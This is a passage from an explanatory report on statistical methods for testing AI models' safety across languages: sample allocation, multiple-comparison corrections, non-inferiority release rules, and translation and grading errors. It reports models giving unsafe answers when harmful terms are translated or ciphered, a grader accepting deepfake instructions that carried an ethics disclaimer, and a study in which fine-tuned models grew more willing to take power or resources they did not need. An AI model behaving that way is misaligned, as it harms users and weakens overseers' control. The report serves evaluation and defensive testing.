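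Reports need to state whether they count prompts or answers. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. It could be from 4 to 20 out of 1,640, so the failure rate per answer was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

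Grading one answer many times adds even less information than asking for a new answer, because a grader that misreads a Hindi answer once will probably misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

### Translations of the same prompt

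If a request is unusually hard to refuse, including it in both the Hindi and the English slice raises the failure rate in both. This shared effect cancels out when the developer subtracts one rate from the other, but not when the developer averages them. If the two rates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3, using the same requests in both slices lowers the variance of the difference by 30% and raises the variance of the average by 30%, compared with using independent requests.

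Comparing two languages on translations of the same prompts is a paired comparison, so McNemar's test applies. The developer counts the requests that fail only in Hindi and those that fail only in English. Pairing helps only if some requests fail in both. In Gaikwad's test, Hindi had seven failures and English none, so no request failed in both. The paired p-value is 0.016, slightly higher than the 0.013 from Fisher's test.

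For a pooled score, the translations of one request belong in one group. In Miller's figures for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers carried about as much information as 700 independent ones. An interval that treated all 2,500 as independent would be about half as wide as it should be.

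Pooling 200 prompts from each of seven languages cuts the random scatter by a factor of about 2.6 only if every language has its own requests. If the seven sets are translations of the same 200 requests, and the correlation is the same as that found for MGSM, the 1,400 prompts are equivalent to about 520 independent ones and the factor is only 1.6. The interval for Hindi alone is the same in both cases, because each request appears only once in Hindi.

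Errors are also correlated across languages. If the new version starts to fail on one request, it may do so in all seven languages, and each language's results will look slightly worse. Small rises in the failure rate on the same prompts in seven languages are much weaker evidence of a general decline than similar rises on seven unrelated sets of prompts.

The developer could avoid this dependence by writing different requests for each language. The average would be more precise, but a gap between Hindi and English might mean only that the Hindi requests were harder. Translated prompts are better for comparing languages, as long as the developer groups them by request when it pools the results.

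### How much do models really disagree across languages?

With translated prompts, a developer can also check whether a model treats the same request alike in every language. In IndicSafe, the test of ten models in 12 South Asian languages, all 12 versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that safety training doesn't transfer reliably between languages, but some of the disagreement may come from how they ran the test.

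Researchers who knew the region wrote the 500 prompts in English, and native speakers translated them. The prompts cover subjects such as caste, religion and health misinformation, and 125 of them are harmless. Each model answered each version once, which produced 60,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled every answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

The "safe" and "refusal" labels overlap because the grader's instructions count an appropriate refusal as safe but also offer "refusal" as a separate label. Among the published examples, an answer that discouraged arson got "safe" and one that declined to help with shoplifting got "refusal". A model that answered the same request by discouraging the crime in Hindi and declining to help in Tamil would count as inconsistent, although neither answer is dangerous.

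The test also cut answers off after 200 tokens. One Kannada answer got the label "ambiguous" because it was incomplete and had not yet taken a clear position. As in Shi and colleagues' test, this limit alone could create differences between languages.

Grading errors could explain a lot more. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 answers and found that the grader had labeled 33 unsafe answers as safe and 15 harmless ones as unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages and the grader made mistakes independently at this rate, the chance that all 12 labels were correct would be 0.88^12, or about 22%.

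Translation errors could lower agreement further. Reviewers checked 720 translations and replaced 28 (3.9%). If the unchecked translations were faulty at the same rate, about 38% of prompts would have at least one bad translation. In the worst case, where every bad translation changed the label, translation and grading errors together would reduce agreement to about 13%, almost exactly the reported figure.

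The calculation shows only that 12.8% is compatible with anything from severe inconsistency in the models to very little. Many bad translations probably left the label unchanged, and grading errors tend to cluster on difficult prompts. If they all fell on a quarter of the prompts, they would cause no disagreement on the other three quarters.

Answer noise also makes the figure harder to interpret. The models chose their words partly at random, and nobody collected a second answer to the same prompt in the same language. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a test with a single run per item can't measure its own noise. A baseline would come from asking each model the Hindi version of each prompt 12 times and counting how often all 12 labels matched. If they matched for 30% of prompts, agreement across languages should be compared with 30% rather than 100%.

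A less demanding measure gives a higher figure. For 63.3% of the harmful prompts, most of the labels across languages classed the response as harmful. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report a "cross-language consistency" of 58% to 85% for individual models. The ten models' figures average 69%, so this must be a different measure from the one that gave 12.8%.

Rates for whole slices are better evidence of a difference between languages, because random errors partly average out over many prompts. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, 30.4% in Bengali and 24.0% in Odia. With 125 prompts per language, chance is very unlikely to produce gaps that large. An error that affects one language more than the others could still contribute to these gaps, and more prompts or answers wouldn't remove it.

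## Dividing the prompts among languages and judging many results at once

A developer with a fixed budget can give Hindi more prompts only by taking them from other languages. Suppose it can run 10,000 prompts on each version of its model and wants to cover ten languages, and the model's failure rate is 1% in each. English accounts for 50% of traffic (the conversations people have with the model), Spanish for 12%, Chinese 9%, German 8%, Hindi 6%, Arabic 5%, Korean 4%, Indonesian 3%, Bengali 2% and Swahili 1%.

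If the developer divides the prompts in proportion to traffic, Swahili gets 100. With independent prompts and a separate set for each version, a failure rate of 1% would then have to rise to about 10% for the test to detect the change with 80% power. If every language gets 1,000 prompts, a rise to about 2.7% is enough in any of them, but the estimate of the failure rate across all conversations is less precise.

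### Four rules for dividing the prompts

In the formulas below, *n* is the total number of prompts, *H* the number of languages and *W* a language's share of traffic. *S* is the standard deviation of a single result in that language, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for a failure rate of *p*.

*Equal allocation* gives each language *n*/*H* prompts. When failure rates are similar across languages, it makes the least precise language's estimate as precise as possible, so it suits a developer that wants to catch a regression in any language.

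*Proportional allocation* gives each language *nW* prompts. The test set then has the same mix of languages as the model's traffic, so the unweighted failure rate over all 10,000 prompts estimates the rate across all conversations.

*Neyman allocation* gives each language *n* × *WS*/Σ*WS* prompts, where Σ means the sum over all languages. This minimises the variance of the overall failure rate, which is the sum of *W*²*S*²/*n*ₕ over the languages, where *n*ₕ is the number of prompts in each. One more prompt lowers a language's term by about *W*²*S*²/*n*ₕ². At the best division, moving a prompt between languages gains nothing, so this reduction must be the same in every language, which makes *n*ₕ proportional to *WS*. The formula assumes that a prompt costs the same in every language and that the developer can estimate *S*, as *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021)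 points out.

If every language has the same failure rate, Neyman allocation is the same as proportional allocation. If Swahili's rate were 4% and all the others 1%, its *S* would roughly double and it would get 195 prompts instead of 100. That is still very few, because Swahili hardly affects the overall rate however badly the model does in it.

*Power allocation* gives each language *n* × *W*^*q*/Σ*W*^*q* prompts. The exponent *q* works like τ in the weighted summary score described earlier. Allocation is proportional to traffic when *q* is 1 and equal when *q* is 0. When *q* is 0.5, English gets only about seven times as many prompts as Swahili, despite having 50 times the traffic. If failure rates are similar across languages, setting *q* to 0.5 minimises the traffic-weighted average variance of the languages' estimated failure rates.

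The original form of power allocation also multiplies each share by the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) credits this form to Bankier. It works badly for rare failures because the allocation depends on whether the developer counts unsafe or safe answers. A language with a 4% failure rate would get half as many prompts as an equally popular one with a 1% rate if the developer counted unsafe answers, and twice as many if it counted safe ones.

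The table compares the rules in the example. The figures in brackets are the lowest new failure rates that the test could distinguish from 1% with 80% power. The last column gives the standard error of the overall failure rate.

| Rule | English | Hindi | Swahili | Overall standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (or Neyman) | 5,000 (1.6%) | 600 (3.4%) | 100 (10%) | 0.10 points |
| Power, *q* = 0.5 | 2,600 (1.9%) | 900 (2.8%) | 370 (4.3%) | 0.11 points |
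| Half equal, half proportional | 3,000 (1.9%) | 800 (2.9%) | 550 (3.5%) | 0.11 points |
| Equal | 1,000 (2.7%) | 1,000 (2.7%) | 1,000 (2.7%) | 0.17 points |

Equal allocation loses the most precision when a few groups make up most of the total. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 8,000 exam-style questions by the model's stated confidence, then estimated its overall accuracy from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 4.56 points when they checked equal numbers from each confidence group and 2.46 points when they checked in proportion to group size. Neyman allocation reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41 points, even though they calculated *S* from the full set of correct answers, which a real tester wouldn't have.

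Estimating *S* from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation worse than an even split. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) simulated experiments with two equally variable groups. Splitting the sample according to the pilot, rather than evenly, raised the mean squared error by 3% when the data followed a bell curve and by 17% to 26% under several other distributions. Rare failures make the problem worse. In a language with a 1% failure rate, a pilot of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no failures. In that case, the estimate of *S* would be zero and the formula would give that language no prompts.

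### Setting a minimum for each language

In the "half equal, half proportional" row, every language gets 500 prompts and the other 5,000 are divided in proportion to traffic. In this example, that split gives Swahili more prompts than the power rule does and makes the overall rate slightly more precise, but it gives the middle-sized languages fewer prompts.

The developer can calculate the minimum number of prompts per language from the smallest regression it needs to catch. Catching a rise from 1% to 3% takes 770 prompts per version in each language, so ten languages need 7,700 of the 10,000 prompts in the budget, and the developer can divide the remaining 2,300 according to traffic. Catching a rise from 1% to 2% takes 2,320 prompts per version, so the same budget covers only four languages. If both versions answer the same prompts and disagree as often as in the earlier Hindi example, 1,100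 prompts per language are enough to catch the same rise, and a budget of 11,000 covers all ten languages.

National statistics offices face the same problem when they need figures for a whole country and for each region. Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou (2012), in *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation*, use a computer search to find the smallest total sample that meets a set tolerance for every group and for the overall figure. *More with Less* (2026) shows why the separate targets matter. Its employment survey required a standard error below 8% of the unemployment figure in every region and below 3% nationally. Neyman allocation met the national target, but the standard error reached 13.5% in the worst region. An allocation designed for all the targets met them with a sample of 91,308.

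The right rule depends on the test. A developer that mainly wants to know the model's overall harm should divide prompts by traffic. One that wants to notice a regression in any language should divide them equally, or set a minimum for each language and accept a less precise overall rate. For a paired comparison, *S* should describe the changes from one version to the next, so a language in which the two versions often disagree needs more prompts, whatever its failure rate.

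### False alarms across many languages

Testing each language separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each independent test has a 5% chance of being significant, the chance of at least one significant result is 30% with seven languages (1 − 0.95^7) and 64% with twenty. In two-sided tests, about half of these results would look like improvements, but the chance of at least one apparent regression is still 16% with seven languages and 40% with twenty.

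If the slices are translations of the same prompts, their results tend to be correlated. False alarms then cluster in the same releases, so the chance of at least one in a given release is lower, but the average number per release is the same.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty languages, each result needs a p-value of at most 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most twenty times 0.25%, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

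The correction also makes real regressions harder to catch. The threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.02, so detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power takes 4,400 prompts per version instead of 2,320, or about (3.02 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)² = 1.9 times as many. If the developer applies the correction without adding prompts, the power in each language falls from 80% to 41%.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer languages. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With seven languages, the developer compares the smallest with 5%/7, the next with 5%/6, the third with 5%/5 and so on, flagging each language until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

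Another approach is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged languages in which nothing has really changed. Under the *Benjamini–Hochberg method*, the developer sorts the p-values in the same way and compares the smallest with 1/7 of 5%, the next with 2/7 of 5%, and so on. The developer then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and flags that language and every language with a smaller p-value. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

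Suppose a seven-language test gives these p-values, and every change is a rise in the failure rate:

| Language | P-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.004 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Korean | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
| Arabic | 0.015 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| Russian | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| French | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| English | 0.48 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
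| Chinese | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, four languages have significant results. Bonferroni flags only Hindi, Holm flags Hindi and Korean, and Benjamini–Hochberg flags Hindi, Korean and Arabic. The stricter methods make sense if a flag automatically blocks the release. If a flag only leads to a second look, a few extra flags do little harm, and missed regressions are the bigger worry.

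The correction has to cover every test the developer ran, including any left unreported. Testing seven languages for both failures and over-refusals makes 14 tests, with a 51% chance of at least one significant result when nothing has changed. When reanalysing the general knowledge scores, Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairs of the nine models, although the question concerned only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking. Holm's method gave the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, to gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Adjusted p-values can tie like this because a weaker result can't have a lower adjusted p-value than a stronger one, so they are a poor way to rank languages by how badly they did.

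### Missing some regressions when several are real

An update can also make a model less safe in several languages at once. If safety has worsened in five languages, and the tests are independent with 80% power each, the chance of detecting all five regressions is 0.8^5, or 33%. With a Bonferroni correction for twenty languages and no extra prompts, this chance falls to about 1%.

For an 80% chance of catching all five regressions, each test needs about 96% power. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,000 prompts per version without a correction and 6,600 with Bonferroni over twenty languages. Few developers will want to run that many prompts in every language. They could run fewer by treating one confirmed regression as a reason to examine the other languages more closely, especially those that got worse without reaching significance.

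### Borrowing information from other languages

A *hierarchical model* estimates the change in all languages together. It assumes that each language's true change comes from a common distribution, and it pulls each measured change towards the group mean, most strongly for small, noisy slices. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which uses such models to decide when a test has collected enough answers, calls this *partial pooling* because it lies between merging all the groups and analysing each one separately.

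Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, adapt a standard version from survey statistics. In its simplest form, the estimate for one language is:

estimate = *γ* × measured change + (1 − *γ*) × group mean, with *γ* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *d*)

Here *d* is the variance of the language's own result and *σ*² is the variance of the true changes among languages. Suppose the true changes typically differ by half a percentage point, the group mean is zero, and the failure rate measured in Hindi rises from 1% to 3%.

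| Hindi prompts per version | Weight on Hindi's own result (*γ*) | Measured rise | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 39% | 2 points | 0.8 points |
| 5,000 | 76% | 2 points | 1.5 points |

The worst of many results usually looks worse than it really is, and pulling the estimates together removes much of that exaggeration. For example, if none of twenty languages has changed and each has 1,000 prompts per version, the worst-looking one will show a rise of about 0.8 points on average. Kawano and colleagues tested their models on a benchmark and on conversations rated by users, both with known true averages. Their estimates were more accurate than those that used each group's data alone, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as intended.

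However, such a model tends to underestimate a regression that occurs in only one language. If Hindi got 2 points worse and no other language changed, the model's estimate with 1,000 prompts would be less than half the true rise. Its 95% interval would run from just above zero to 1.5 points, which excludes the true value. Hindi's data alone would give an interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points.

Keto and Pahkinen, for example, repeatedly sampled 112 of the 9,815 flats for sale in 14 Finnish districts and used a model of this general kind to estimate prices in each district. Flats in Helsinki cost more than three times the overall average. With eight flats from each district, the Helsinki estimate had a bias of 11%, the largest of any district. The bias fell to 6% under a rule that gave Helsinki 21 flats.

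One reply is that, in Kawano and colleagues' formula, *d* shrinks as a slice grows, so the estimate approaches the language's own result. This helps little with a slice of 200. The model also estimates *σ*² from the data, so it pulls the estimates less when languages really do differ, but seven or ten languages are too few to estimate *σ*² well. If only one language has changed, the others keep the estimate of *σ*² small.

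Another option is to pull each language's estimate towards those of similar languages. One version of Kawano and colleagues' method does this with nested categories, and a developer could use resource tiers as the categories. But languages in the same tier can move in opposite directions. In Qin and colleagues' results, described earlier, safety training raised the failure rate by 16 points in Javanese and lowered it by 13 in Bengali, though both count as low-resource in the usual 2023 tiers.

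The simplest safeguard is to publish both the language's own result and the pooled estimate, and to use the language's own result to decide whether to investigate. A flagged language should be investigated even if its pooled estimate is low. The pooled estimate is useful for judging how large a regression probably is and which of several flagged languages to examine first.

### Showing that any drop is small

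Many release rules allow an update unless tests show a statistically significant drop in safety in at least one language. This rewards weak tests, because a harmful update is more likely to pass when the developer uses fewer prompts.

A *non-inferiority* test reverses the burden of proof. The developer sets a margin, the largest rise in the failure rate that it would accept, and releases the update only if the data rule out a rise of that size or more. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval has to lie below the margin, and that the developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results. If the prompts come in related groups, the developer has to account for the grouping when calculating the interval.

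With a margin of 1 percentage point, the two rules can disagree in either direction:

| 95% interval for the change in failure rate | Significant rise? | Rise of 1 point or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 to +0.8 points | No | Yes |
| −0.5 to +1.8 points | No | No |
| +0.1 to +0.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| +0.3 to +2.5 points | Yes | No |

In the second row, the developer knows too little to draw a conclusion. In the third, the model has got worse, but by an amount the developer had decided to accept.

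*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) reports a real example of the second row. It tested whether a system that adds material to a model's prompts made answers to unrelated questions worse, scoring the answers from 0 to 5 and using a margin of 0.25. In a study of one model, the interval ran from 0.00 to +0.13, well within the margin. In another study, of five models, the interval for cases where the system wrongly added material ran from −0.63 to +0.05. The paper reports that it detected no drop there but couldn't rule out one larger than the margin.

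Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the two rules' approval rates can differ. If an update lowers a score by 0.20, the developer would accept a drop of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10, the rule that tests for significant harm approves the update 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule approves it less than 0.1% of the time.

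Adding slices widened the gap between the two rules in their simulations. Each slice had 512 examples, and one got worse by a tenth more than the tolerance while the others improved. With a single slice, the rule that looked for significant harm approved the update 93% of the time. With 32 slices and a Bonferroni correction, it approved the update 99.7% of the time, because the correction made harm harder to establish. The non-inferiority rule approved it 2.6% of the time. Few of these approvals would have been disastrous, since the harmful slice was so close to the tolerance, but the simulations show that correcting for false alarms makes a rule that looks for significant harm more lenient.

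A non-inferiority rule that requires every language to pass doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If the model has got worse in Hindi by more than the margin, the update can pass overall only if it wrongly passes the Hindi test. Adding other languages can only give the update more chances to fail.

This strictness also makes safe updates more likely to fail. If nothing has changed and each of seven languages has an 80% chance of passing, all seven pass only 21% of the time, assuming independent results. With a margin of 1 point and versions that disagree on 1.4% of prompts, an update needs about 2,000 prompts per language to have an 80% chance of passing all seven, compared with 1,100 for a single language. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public set of handwritten digits, the test was too small for its tolerances and rejected every update, including some that improved average accuracy.

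Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old version available and reverting to it whenever an update fails. A developer that instead adjusts the model and retests it on the same prompts until something passes will eventually get a lucky result. In their simulation of 100 harmful candidates tested on the same data, at least one passed 97.5% of the time. Dividing the significance level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3%. A developer that repairs a Hindi regression therefore needs new Hindi prompts to show that the repair worked, unless it planned for repeated attempts in advance.

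### Screening all languages, then retesting a few

Few developers have the resources to run thousands of prompts in every language. A two-stage test runs a moderate number in each language first, then uses the rest on languages that look worse.

Suppose the developer tests twenty languages, and one has regressed as Hindi did in the earlier paired example, with 1.2% of prompts newly failing and 0.2% newly fixed.

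1. It screens every language with 910 prompts and flags any whose failure rate has risen by more than 1.28 standard errors. This loose threshold catches the real regression 90% of the time and flags 10% of unchanged languages.
2. It retests each flagged language on 1,460 fresh prompts, using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 standard errors. This again catches the real regression 90% of the time, but only 2.5% of unchanged languages fail it.

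Overall, the test detects the regression 81% of the time. An unchanged language fails both stages 0.25% of the time, so the chance of any false alarm in twenty languages is about 5%. On average, about three languages need a retest and the whole test uses about 22,300 prompts. A single-stage test with similar power and the same limit on false alarms needs 1,850 prompts per language, or 37,000 in all.

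The saving depends on writing or translating the second set of prompts only after the screening. Preparing 1,460 reserve prompts in all twenty languages would cost more than the single-stage test. The developer therefore needs translators who can work at short notice, and the release schedule needs to allow time for their work.

The retest has to use fresh prompts because a language gets flagged partly through bad luck, and rerunning the same prompts would repeat any bad luck in how they were chosen. For the same reason, the developer should estimate the size of the regression from the retest alone.

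A language that passes the screening hasn't passed a non-inferiority test. The developer can apply that stricter test to the languages of its main markets and to high-risk languages, and report the minimum detectable change for the rest.

### Checking the test itself

Kaplan's October 2026 study of drift in model behaviour followed a similar two-stage plan, with types of behaviour in place of languages. A preliminary run scored a model on seven types of behaviour before and after harmful training. The average score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the score for turning down power or resources the model didn't need, which Kaplan calls the self-interest measure, fell by about 18 points.

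Kaplan then wrote 30 new questions on self-interest, each in six wordings. The drop on these was 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). This is smaller than the preliminary estimate, as one would expect after picking the behaviour with the largest change, but that estimate was so rough (7 to 30 points) that chance could also explain the difference.

The study also tested its method by comparing Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B each with itself, the *null test* described earlier. This produced 1 false alarm in 40 on accepting human oversight, none in 40 on harmful requests and 2 in 40 on self-interest. A developer can do the same by running the old version twice in every language and counting the apparent regressions.

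To check that the method would detect a real change, which a null test can't show, Kaplan used *positive controls*, models with a known fault. Each was trained on 6,000 answers to medical questions, a chosen share of which contained subtly harmful advice. Kaplan compared each model with a copy trained only on correct advice. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest. Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off.

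| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning off, the measured change grew steadily with the harmful share. With reasoning on, no change was detectable at harmful shares up to 75%. The same trained model could therefore pass or fail depending on a setting that many operators change to save money. A developer could make a similar control for Hindi by deliberately weakening a copy of its model and checking whether testing on the Hindi slice detects the change.

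Kaplan also calculated the minimum detectable change for each comparison. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On harmful requests, which had only 35 questions with one wording each, it was 11 to 23 points. With that few prompts in a language, a test would catch only a very large regression.

Where no change appeared, Kaplan reported an *equivalence bound*, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% because an equivalence test checks each direction separately at 5%. Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, had a measured change of −1.2 points and a bound of 2.9. Llama trained on correct advice differed from the original Llama by −2.2 points, with a bound of 8.6. An ordinary significance test would have shown no significant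 change for either, but only Qwen's result rules out a shift of 5 points.

Kaplan used 5 points as the threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments, but didn't formally set it as a margin before taking the measurements. A release test would have to set the margin in advance. The bound also applies only to the set-up tested. The Qwen model with a bound of 2.9 points was 30 points worse with reasoning switched off.

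## Translation and grading errors that differ by language

The sample sizes in the earlier sections assume that every prompt means the same thing in Hindi as in English, and that the grader labels every answer correctly. If either assumption is false, adding prompts doesn't correct the resulting error. Suppose the model fails on 1% of Hindi prompts, but the grader also labels 3% of its safe Hindi answers unsafe. The measured failure rate will be about 4% whether the test uses 200 prompts or 200,000. The larger test will have a narrower confidence interval, but it will still be centered near 4% instead of 1%.

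These errors also differ by language, so they can create a gap between Hindi and English that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

### From the English prompt to the safety label

Vij and colleagues describe a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes in which errors occurred at every stage. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting. The Malay translation used *menyalin*, which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. If the grader sees only the Malay prompt, it will probably label a helpful answer safe, and the developer will record a pass on a forgery request that the model never received. If the grader compares the answer with the English original, it may label the same answer unsafe.

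A correctly translated prompt can also stop being a valid test. One prompt was written as if *The Waste Land* were under copyright, but the Cantonese reviewer worked under Canadian law, and T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

If both versions of a model answer the same faulty prompts, the faults don't create a regression, but they can make a real one harder to detect. Suppose a fifth of the Hindi prompts have lost their harmful meaning in translation. If the failure rate on the other prompts rises from 1% to 2%, the rate across all the prompts rises only from 0.8% to 1.6%, and detecting the change takes about 2,900 prompts per version instead of 2,320.

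Errors also arise when the model's answer has nothing to do with the prompt. The Telugu reviewer noted that many answers counted as harmless only for this reason. In French, one prompt hid a question about the first moon landing in a simple cipher. The model decoded it wrongly, as a question about the world's largest country, and its answer passed.

Counting incoherent answers as safe can make a model look less safe just because it has become more coherent, as with Swahili and Javanese earlier. Suppose 30% of a model's Hindi answers are gibberish and 2% of the rest are unsafe, so 1.4% of all its answers are unsafe. If an update cuts the gibberish to 10% and changes nothing else, that rate rises to 1.8%. Users do get more harmful answers, but the safeguards are no weaker. If the update had increased the gibberish instead, the model would have looked safer.

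Models may also answer in a language other than the prompt's. One of the two models in the exercise replied to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu results give little evidence about the safety of its Telugu answers.

Finally, the grader can misread the answer. Its most common mistake in the exercise was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help. In one case, a model responded to a Telugu prompt with step-by-step instructions for an unauthorised deepfake advertisement, and the grader accepted them because a short discussion of ethics followed. In Farsi, the grader usually missed refusals that came after an explanation instead of at the start.

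### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data

A developer that reuses existing prompts inherits their faults, which may not appear in a dataset's overall description. Onuoha and colleagues therefore audited each language in a dataset separately, covering 25 language slices from 21 sources: 7 in Hausa, 10 in Swahili and 8 in French. For each slice they filled in 31 fields, such as who wrote the prompts, whether a native speaker reviewed them and how many there are. They checked the claims against the paper's methods and tables, then the online repository, then the released files.

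The clearest comparison, mentioned earlier, is between the Hausa and Swahili translations in *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages. Both were made by the same process. *UbuntuGuard* scored the translations automatically and set 70 as the lowest acceptable score.

| Translated material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policy documents | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

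The Hausa policy documents fell below the threshold, but the builders released them anyway. A scoring program that scores Hausa more harshly is unlikely to be the explanation, because the Hausa conversations did well. However, the threshold is weakly supported, because it rests on a small sample that one native speaker per language checked, and the builders also applied it to seven languages for which they had no expert reviewer.

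Onuoha and colleagues also recorded which types of harm each language's data covers. In the table, "native" means people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means translators adjusted it to the local culture.

| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native |
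| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Native | Translated only |

A developer that built a Hausa slice from these sources couldn't test self-harm, and a model could get a perfect score despite the omission. The gaps depend partly on what researchers collected, not only on how much data a language has. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected posts around an election, while French has none.

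Even the number of prompts can be misleading. One paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its public release contains 300. A Swahili collection of 101,014 items merges three older collections, so testing a model on both the merged collection and an older one does not provide two independent tests.

Only six of the 25 slices had a figure for agreement between human labellers in that language. The lowest, for Swahili, was 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When labellers disagree this much, their labels are not a reliable standard for judging a grader. The audit has a similar weakness because one person assessed each slice, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

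### Machine translation, post-editing and native authorship

A developer can translate English prompts by machine, pay a native speaker to correct the machine translations (*post-editing*), or pay native speakers to write new prompts. Each option usually costs more than the one before it, but post-editing adds less to the cost when the machine translation is good.

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to leave out |
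|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Computer time | Tone, slang and local references; nobody notices prompts that have lost their harmful meaning |
| Post-editing | A fluent reader for every prompt, plus rewriting | Harms that the English authors didn't think of |
| Native authorship | Writers who know the language and the type of harm, plus a second reviewer | A matching English prompt for comparison |

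Vij and colleagues' translator had to rewrite much of the Cantonese machine translation because the program kept mixing in Mandarin. Some of the Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so any error in the first translation carried over into the second.

Checking a multilingual test can take a lot of work. Shi and colleagues had at least two people review each of the 145,440 candidates for their ten-language test of image and text prompts. The reviewers rejected 31% of the candidates and corrected 18% of those they kept. Some of the faults were in the images rather than the translations, so a text-only test may need less repair.

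Post-editing corrects the wording of a translated prompt but usually keeps the original scenario. Many prompts in the joint exercise named Japanese people or places, regardless of the language being tested. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from what people might type to a chatbot. Prompts written by native speakers can avoid both problems, but they aren't necessarily good. One native Hausa set in the audit had 14 prompts from a single author, and no other native speaker had reviewed them.

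To find a regression in Hindi, the developer compares two versions of the model on the same Hindi prompts. These prompts don't need English equivalents, so ones originally written in Hindi are the better choice if the developer can get enough of them. To compare Hindi with English, the developer needs translated prompts, preferably post-edited ones.

### Prompts that are only partly translated

Translators often leave some words in English. Under the guidelines for the joint exercise, translators were to keep names and computer code, and to keep technical terms unless they were sure of the official translation. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which part of a prompt stays in English.

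In one study, researchers divided each harmful prompt into a request, such as "write a script", and the harmful act, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". They translated only one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the other in English. Four models answered both versions of 190 prompts.

Mistral Small 4 had the largest difference. It refused 13.7 percentage points less often when the harmful act was in Spanish than when the request was (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9), and it gave unsafe answers to 22.6% of the prompts instead of 11.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5 points less often in both languages when the harmful act was the translated part, and DeepSeek did so only in Spanish. These smaller differences weren't significant after correction for multiple tests, and GPT-5.4-mini refused nearly every prompt.

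The Mistral result did hold after the correction, but Zhou and colleagues added that model after seeing the first results. The harmful act was also usually longer than the request, so the amount of foreign text may matter more than which part is foreign. Still, a translator who leaves the harmful term in English could make a model look safer than it would be with a fully translated prompt. Testers should therefore give both versions of a model exactly the same text, including any words left in English.

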